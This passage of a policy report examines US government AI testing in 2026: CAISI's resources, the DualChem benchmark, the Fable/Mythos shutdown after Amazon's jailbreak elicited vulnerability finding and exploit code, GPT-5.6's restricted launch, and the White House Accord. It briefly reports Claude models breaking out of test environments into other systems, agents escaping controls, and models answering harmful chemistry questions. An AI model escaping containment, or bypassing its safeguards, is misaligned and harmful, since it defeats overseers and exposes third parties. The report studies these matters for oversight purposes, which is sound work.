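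Not all outsiders accept the center's account of the race with China. In spring 2026 it put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American leaders and reported that the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed to a steady gap in an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and suspected the center of a political agenda. The center's use of private tests may explain the difference, since they can reveal weaknesses that public tests miss, but outsiders cannot rerun them and have to trust the center for that part of the result.

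### A chemistry test built with Scale

The center can also get a company to build a test for it. In February 2025 it signed a research agreement with Scale AI, which makes evaluation tools for governments and businesses. The first product, a chemistry test called DualChem, appeared about 20 months later, on 28 October 2026. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

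DualChem has 600 realistic questions, on topics such as designing and making molecules, whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Most earlier tests asked for something obviously harmful. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. The typical model was right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Refusals were no more common where the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to what Scale's researchers had expected.

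It is hard to tell from an accuracy of 67% how dangerous a model is. A novice following a recipe with one wrong step may end up with nothing, while an expert may notice and correct the mistake. Governments most need to know the uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. On 24 November the center asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

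Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" in other fields. That would help a center with too few staff to write its own. But Scale also works for private companies, so the government would need enough expertise of its own to check the questions and scoring.

### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the center $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that time, the number of American developers with testing agreements rose from two to five. Congress provided the first $10 million in a year when it cut NIST's whole budget by nearly 12%, and two members of Congress asked unsuccessfully for another $10 million, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades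 to nuclear emergency response*.

The center also received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal government technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund Announces Investments in Nuclear Safety and AI Governance* (2024) announced the funding. Transformer calls the money a loan and spreads it over two years, which brings the center's total funding to about $15 million this year. Representative Haley Stevens called it a one-time grant, but either way the center can't count on it every year.

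This extra money explains why published comparisons with Britain disagree. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the American center's, while the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both are about right. At $1.25–1.35 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is worth $83–89 million, which is 5.5 to 5.9 times the American center's $15 million with the extra money and 8.3 to 8.9 times its $10 million without it. The smaller ratio is better for comparing what the two bodies can do this year, and the larger one for comparing what they can plan on.

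Neither ratio includes everything the two governments spend on testing AI. The NSA, for example, has its own Super Intelligence Security Center. But the NSA does much of its work in secret, and it has priorities other than telling companies and the public how dangerous a model is.

### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American center, according to Transformer. If that ratio applies to AISI's 100 or more technical staff, the American center has a few dozen people. Its $10 million budget could hardly support more. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, puts the top federal salary at around $250,000. Forty people at that salary would use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for computing power.

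Staff quality is less of a problem. Transformer describes the center as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. But the center could easily lose people like him, and hiring replacements is slow.

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center would benefit from more resources. Experts in testing can easily earn more in the private sector, so Kratsios wanted to bring talented people in for "tours of duty". This is a sensible way to recruit people who won't make a career in government. It also means that the center will hire from AI companies and many of its staff will go back to them. An administration that distrusts a particular company will therefore sometimes distrust the best candidate for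 a job because of their ties to that company.

With so few people, the center struggles to tell the rest of government what it knows. IFP, a Washington think tank, writes that briefings to policymakers are infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". It says, for example, that nobody has the resources to find out whether the AI systems already running on the government's most sensitive networks have flaws an attacker could use.

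Transformer also reported that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American center. This is weak evidence that the center finds less, because companies choose what goes into those documents and the center may have reported problems privately or in classified form. In 2025 both companies said that joint work with AISI and the center had exposed weaknesses in their safeguards.

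### Two directors in four months

The administration's distrust of Anthropic had already affected the center's leadership. The White House forced out Collin Burns in April 2026, four days into the job, and Chris Fall became director. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become head of NIST on 30 June, also became the center's acting director.

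A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always going to be temporary. The department expected to announce a successor "in the coming weeks". In early November, 16 weeks later, the center still had no permanent director. Raman, the acting director, runs an institute with responsibilities far beyond AI, so the center has had only part of Raman's attention while it negotiates with some of the world's richest companies.

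Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why both directors had gone. Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. The department's account of Fall's departure contradicts Khanna's, and the public evidence doesn't show which is correct.

### The halt to published assessments

In June 2026 the administration told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while it implemented the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the instruction. The center could still test models and share results within the government. Some officials thought the order was giving a new group work the center already did.

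The instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. There is a case for keeping the details of a broken safeguard secret until the developer has fixed it, but the case for keeping overall scores secret is weaker, because AISI was publishing results for leading American models all year. The center also included Mythos Preview's hacking scores in its report on GLM-5.2, published a month after the pause.

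The halt drew criticism from the president's own party. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the center publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

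The halt was not complete at first, since the center published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. But Khanna complained that it had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study them in its own AI Action Plan. NIST's news list shows no further model assessments from August to early December.

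On 16 October, the center, the NSA and CISA published guidance listing ten practices for companies whose AI agents break out of their controls during training or testing. The agencies asked developers to report such incidents and near misses to the center and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These reports could give the government information about models that companies use only internally. But reporting is voluntary, and the more embarrassing an incident is, the more reason a company has to withhold it.

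### Closer to the White House

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center, so the public doesn't know what the staff are expected to report, or whether the White House can change a finding.

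Critics fear that the center could alter or play down results to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, sees a wider effort to treat model safety as a national security issue and decide it in secret. Toh argues that this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should have to explain such important decisions in public.

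Others think the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of the summer lend this view some support. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and the center seems to have tested the model days before the government took it offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. The people who mattered were those the president listened to, and a center that reports to the White House might at least get its results to them.

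The center was also less independent before the change than the critics imply. The White House had already removed one director and stopped the public reports when the center answered only to Commerce. But the new arrangement makes it easier to interfere unnoticed, because an official who sees a draft can ask for changes before anyone outside sees it.

Britain's AISI is close to the head of government, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. It still publishes unwelcome results, so outsiders can see at least some of what it tells ministers. The American center stopped publishing and is now moving closer to the White House, so outsiders have little to compare with what officials say about a model. No statute establishes the center, so the White House could make the arrangement permanent, or end it, without asking Congress.

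## United States: the 2026 White House reviews of unreleased models

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted models from two American developers. It used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two newly launched models, and two weeks later it had OpenAI limit the launch of another. Both restrictions came within a month of an executive order that made government review of such models voluntary.

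### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, after months of argument between officials who worried about AI hacking and officials who opposed regulation. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model before release. The final version allows up to 30 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

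Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the process. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified set of tests measuring how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

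A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model. Trusted partners are outside organisations that receive a model early. Companies that run critical infrastructure, for example, can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The developer and the government choose the partners together, but the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

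The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. The order does not cover the time between the two.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. This gives companies limited protection, because officials can still use a different law, as the Commerce Department did ten days after Trump signed the order. Another clause prevents companies from enforcing the order in court.

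### How Fable and Mythos went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work.

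A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

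Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a narrower jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. Fortune (2026) reports that they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

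On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat it did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

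According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick acted at Trump's direction and told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the goal was to take the models offline. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence over the president. Those involved included Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

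The main technical evidence was Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. If that is right, attackers could still get everything described in Amazon's report from other models after Fable was withdrawn.

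Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Other security experts made a similar point in an open letter. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Officials could reasonably worry about a company that responds too slowly to warnings, but that concern is separate from what the jailbreak let people do.

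The government's own evidence is harder to assess because it has not published its tests. The US official told Axios that the government ran them once it was clear that the issue needed attention. CAISI's tests, apparently run days before the shutdown, had little visible effect on the decision.

The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The department cited, among other grounds, the risk that a model would reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, yet the controls covered foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the controls. Courts rarely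 settle such questions in days, so even a weak legal claim was enough to remove the models.

### How Anthropic got them back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. According to the US official, CAISI and the NSA said the first changes weren't good enough, so Anthropic made more. The government's testers had played little part in the decision to restrict the models, but they apparently helped set the terms for restoring them.

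On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after agency heads approved the changes and Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

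Nobody has published the standard that Fable had to meet. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure that the model had "alignment" with American interests, which a tester cannot measure. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old ones too, it is unclear why Fable had to stay offline until Anthropic replaced them. CAISI could have explained this, but the administration had told it to pause its public reports that month.

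Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a "significant" amount of computing power for testing. CAISI needs all of this because of its limited budget, but it would then depend on Anthropic, a company it examines, for computing power as well as for the models.

The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 would not have settled the dispute, because it measures how well a model can hack, and officials already knew that the model behind Fable and Mythos was very good at that. They needed to know how much of that ability a particular jailbreak gave an attacker.

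Anthropic has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would consider how much more the jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. A government would want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

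### How OpenAI came to delay GPT-5.6

By late June, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch.

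OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). To add customers, it sent the government a list and got feedback. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives said they couldn't share how the White House made its choices.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version of GPT‑5.6 was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript software, while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI's model found bugs in the software behind Chrome and Firefox, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety framework.

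The White House has not said what evidence led to its request. Two weeks earlier, after the Fable shutdown, an administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. That may explain the request, since OpenAI's ExploitBench result suggests that GPT-5.6 was at about that level.

CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. The company set the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

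That was legally correct, since no official had ordered OpenAI to do anything. But OpenAI had been planning an open launch, and it agreed to the limits while Fable was still offline. It complained publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks developers comply partly because they fear what the administration would do otherwise, and partly because their own models increasingly alarm them. In *Locked Down*, he writes that "no sane AI developer" will now simply release a frontier model.

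The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank consistently opposes the administration, but its description of the effect seems fair. An ordinary licensing system, though, would give companies a published standard to meet and a way to appeal, and OpenAI had neither.

### The framework since August

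On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, but smaller developers objected to the secrecy. They have a practical reason to object, since they need to know the rules to plan their launches.

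Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covers, who can see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question had become urgent in September, when the White House asked AISI to wait for American testers. American reviews now seem routine, but outsiders can't check how long they take or whether officials keep to the 30 days.

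This secrecy makes it easier for officials to delay a release without openly blocking it. Leicht argues that once the NSA sees a model first, officials who dislike the model can take longer to test it. The developer would struggle to tell a slow evaluation from a refusal.

### Who can check the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides whether a model meets it. The order supports most of this objection. The Treasury and CISA share the work of building the benchmark, and the director must consult other officials. But the director does not need their agreement, and they all serve the same president.

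Many regulators both write and apply standards, and they can do so credibly when outsiders can read the standard and challenge the result. In the White House reviews, outsiders can do neither. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

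Officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers could catch some mistakes. But a developer has much more reason to contest a test that overstates its model's hacking ability than one that understates it, so it is least likely to report the errors that let a dangerous model through.

The Federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centers as outside assessors, with federal agencies still making the final decision. The government has 42 of these centers, each with a long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The Federation's candidates include centers run by the non-profit MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, which already do AI and security work in secure facilities. The Federation accepts that outside assessment would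 take extra time and money, but thinks the centers' existing contracts, buildings and staff would keep the cost manageable.

The plan's weakness is that the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so a center that depends on Pentagon contracts would be checking the work of its sponsor's own agency. It could still catch honest technical mistakes, which may be the most common kind, but it would be a weaker safeguard against a conclusion that suited the department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* separately proposes a new center under the Commerce Department that could compete with industry for staff. That would put more distance between the assessor and the NSA, but the center would first have to be built.

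The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This would cost little and would make favouritism easier to spot. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other party's. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but if the criteria were secret, the public might never find out about such a case.

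### Secrecy, speed and the missing procedure

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Hickok, who is critical of the order, accepts that publishing the benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. A developer could also use it to train a model to score just below the threshold. But neither reason applies to the length of a review, the name of the official who decides, or the qualifications of a trusted partner. Assessors with security clearances could check the benchmark while it stays secret.

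The case for speed is also strong, because if someone found a universal jailbreak for a model as good at hacking as Mythos, attackers could start using it within hours. Officials need to be able to suspend access before they fully understand the problem. Even critics of the June decisions accept some power of this kind. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary one, subject to court review. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism.

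In the Fable case, though, the government acted within about a day and then spent more than two weeks working out what to do about the jailbreak. The most useful early test would have been to try Amazon's technique, or a plain request for the same code, on models already on sale. CAISI could probably have done that in a day or two, during a short suspension.

CAISI had capable staff and a cooperative developer, but officials did not have to ask for its advice or explain why they ignored it. A rule could require the commerce secretary to get a written assessment from CAISI within 48 hours of suspending a model, and to give reasons for continuing the suspension. The secretary could still overrule the testers. Without such a rule, officials in a hurry could bypass a federally funded research center as easily as they bypassed CAISI.

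## United States: the White House Accord, advisory boards and industry forums

In the summer of 2026, White House officials held back models built by two developers. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document that leaves the companies to check themselves. The document is the latest in a series of American pledges, boards and working groups since 2023 that bring officials and companies together without binding either.

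### What the companies signed

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI). Anthropic had recently reported four accidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and 73% of respondents in a September poll worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, as The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports.

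The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
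- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose an agent in a hacking test reaches the open internet. The company's monitoring should catch it. If it doesn't, the internal team should find out why. The auditor should notice if the team has overlooked the weakness, and the directors should ask why management hasn't fixed it. This works only if the people at each stage can see what happened at the previous one and criticise it without losing their jobs or contracts.

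The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). But the published wording does not let companies inspect one another, as nuclear operators do in peer reviews, and each company answers to its own board.

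Two important developers are missing from the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord is inconsistent about how much its six signatories promised. A former government negotiator complains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that this wording is too vague for anyone to prove a breach. A later sentence in the accord is firmer, describing the companies as "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. A company would therefore break its commitment by doing nothing, though it could plausibly claim to have kept it by doing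 very little.

### Who picks the auditor?

The accord does not specify who chooses the external auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, 2026), so each company will probably choose its own. There is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that no federal agency supervises compliance and that companies face no penalty for a breach. The accord also sets no deadlines.

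Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how a company could meet the commitment with a nearly worthless audit. It could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. The auditor could then issue a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the problem is real. A company would satisfy the accord whether its auditor spent months attacking its models or checked only that it had written down its procedures.

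Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, and reports that state what the auditor did not examine. These requests are modest, but it is harder to say what an auditor of AI should know. Few people have both a security researcher's understanding of how models behave under attack and a professional auditor's ability to test whether an organisation follows its own rules.

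The accord's most serious omission is the government's role. The only recipient of audit reports mentioned in the accord is the company's board committee. If an auditor found that a model's safeguards were failing, the company could keep the report to itself and leave officials uninformed without breaking any of its commitments.

The former negotiator worked for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. When CFIUS allows a purchase on conditions, the law requires those conditions to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord might prove effective, but it gives the government no way to verify, monitor or enforce anything.

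### What has happened since

Trump said on the day of the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not name possible members or say what powers it would have. Such a board would need to be independent of the people it policed. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The donation would make the president's choice of members harder to trust, though it doesn't show that the couple got anything in return.

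On 4 October Trump instead announced a Super Intelligence Force of four senior officials, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the announcement set no timeline and did not explain what authority the group would have. Nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

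Clayton said the group would examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. Clayton pointed to finance as a model, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the industry. The comparison is useful, but it supports stronger regulation than the accord provides. The Federal Reserve has examiners inside large banks and can make a bank hold more capital if it distrusts the bank's calculations. Nobody in the American government has similar power over an AI developer's safety tests.

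The FTC, a member of the Force, may already have more power over the companies than the Force itself. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, the FTC disclosed the day after the signing that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they contain their models and what they disclose. The commentary reports that the agency planned to compel testimony from OpenAI and Anthropic, and from METR, the non-profit that had audited several of the incidents. Compelled testimony could give the government information that the accord doesn't. But an outside evaluator that expects investigators to demand its files may write more cautiously, and developers may tell it less.

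The companies have moved faster than the government on the external auditor. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating and overseeing AI, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, 40 times the $10 million Congress gives the Commerce Department's testing center.

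Under this plan, evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI unit, will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Unlike government testers who receive a finished model, they will be able to see how the company trains a model and decides to release it. The accord's published wording calls only for independent assessments, not for all the companies to embed outside experts, as Sanger writes it does. Anthropic's plan therefore goes further than the accord asks.

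It also shows how hard independence is to arrange. Accenture has a separate business helping clients adopt Anthropic's models, so a damning report could hurt its sales. Anthropic has suggested that pooled industry money or a government-backed fund might eventually pay for evaluators. Either would be an improvement, because no single developer could then cut off funding to an evaluator that criticised it.

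### The pledges of 2023

The accord resembles an agreement President Biden made in July 2023 with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more had joined by July 2024. The companies promised to test their models internally and externally before release, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect their models' weights, and help people recognise AI-generated content. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes some continuity between those commitments and Trump's June 2026 executive order on early government access.

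The 2023 pledges were more detailed than the accord and expressly covered sharing information with governments, but they had no enforcement and no equivalent of the board committee. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average company got just over half the available points, and 11 of the 16 got none for protecting model weights. A company that scored zero could have had good security without disclosing it, but outsiders had no way to tell.

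The pledges' main effect was on the government. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew voluntary promises would not be enough and therefore followed them with an executive order. That order led to the testing center in the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, though the center survived. The revocation is a warning for anyone who sees the accord as a first step towards regulation, because a president can cancel an executive order in a day.

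### A board and a consortium

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board with 22 members. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with the heads of an airline and an oil company, civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor. The board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

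That November the department published a framework, written with the board, that divided responsibility among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Developers, for example, should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and operators should monitor how the systems perform once installed. This was useful because an AI failure in a power grid could involve all of these groups, and each might assume another was handling it. But the framework was voluntary, and the board had little time to promote it, because in January 2025 the new administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, a purge that also removed the Cyber Safety Review Board.

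In February 2024, NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to help its new AI Safety Institute develop guidelines. Members signed research agreements and joined working groups on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and labelling AI-generated content. A group of that size can tell NIST whether a draft guideline is practical, but it is a poor place for a company to disclose a dangerous flaw in its newest model, because its competitors are also members.

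The government made the best-documented change to the consortium's work. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Neither the board nor the consortium was responsible for approving model releases, and neither is publicly known to have changed a company's decision to release a model. Their advice could improve general practice, but a new administration could dismiss the advisers or redirect their work within weeks.

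### The Frontier Model Forum

Frontier AI developers have their own non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, which doesn't depend on who is president. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on safety practices and helped create a fund of more than $10 million for outside research.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse them, and dangerous capabilities. For example, a company that discovers a way to get past its safeguards against biological weapons can warn the others before attackers try the same method on their models.

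The government is not a party to this agreement. It can read what the Forum publishes, and members can choose to tell officials more. This can be haphazard, as the Fable episode shows. Amazon and Anthropic are both members, and the agreement covers weaknesses like Amazon's jailbreak, but the White House first heard of the jailbreak through a passing remark on a call.

Antitrust law also limits what the members can do together. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing details of a security flaw is usually safe. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to delay new models or stop training above a certain size would be much riskier, because it would reduce competition even if its purpose was safety. Companies can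 ask the Justice Department in advance how it would view a plan, but the answer takes time.

Antitrust risk also affects the accord, since its signatories are competitors who have agreed to meet regularly and set standards. Trump's signature doesn't exempt those meetings from antitrust law. Ferguson, whose agency enforces that law, has described the leading companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, according to AI Central. Company lawyers may therefore advise against discussing anything more ambitious than testing methods.

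### When prevention fails

The accord, the Forum and the companies' own safety policies are mostly about preventing accidents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that they neglect how to respond when one happens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have thresholds that trigger stronger internal safeguards. But no company knows what the others, the cloud providers or the government would do if, say, a model copied itself onto outside computers but did nothing obviously dangerous. They would have to discuss this for the first time during the crisis.

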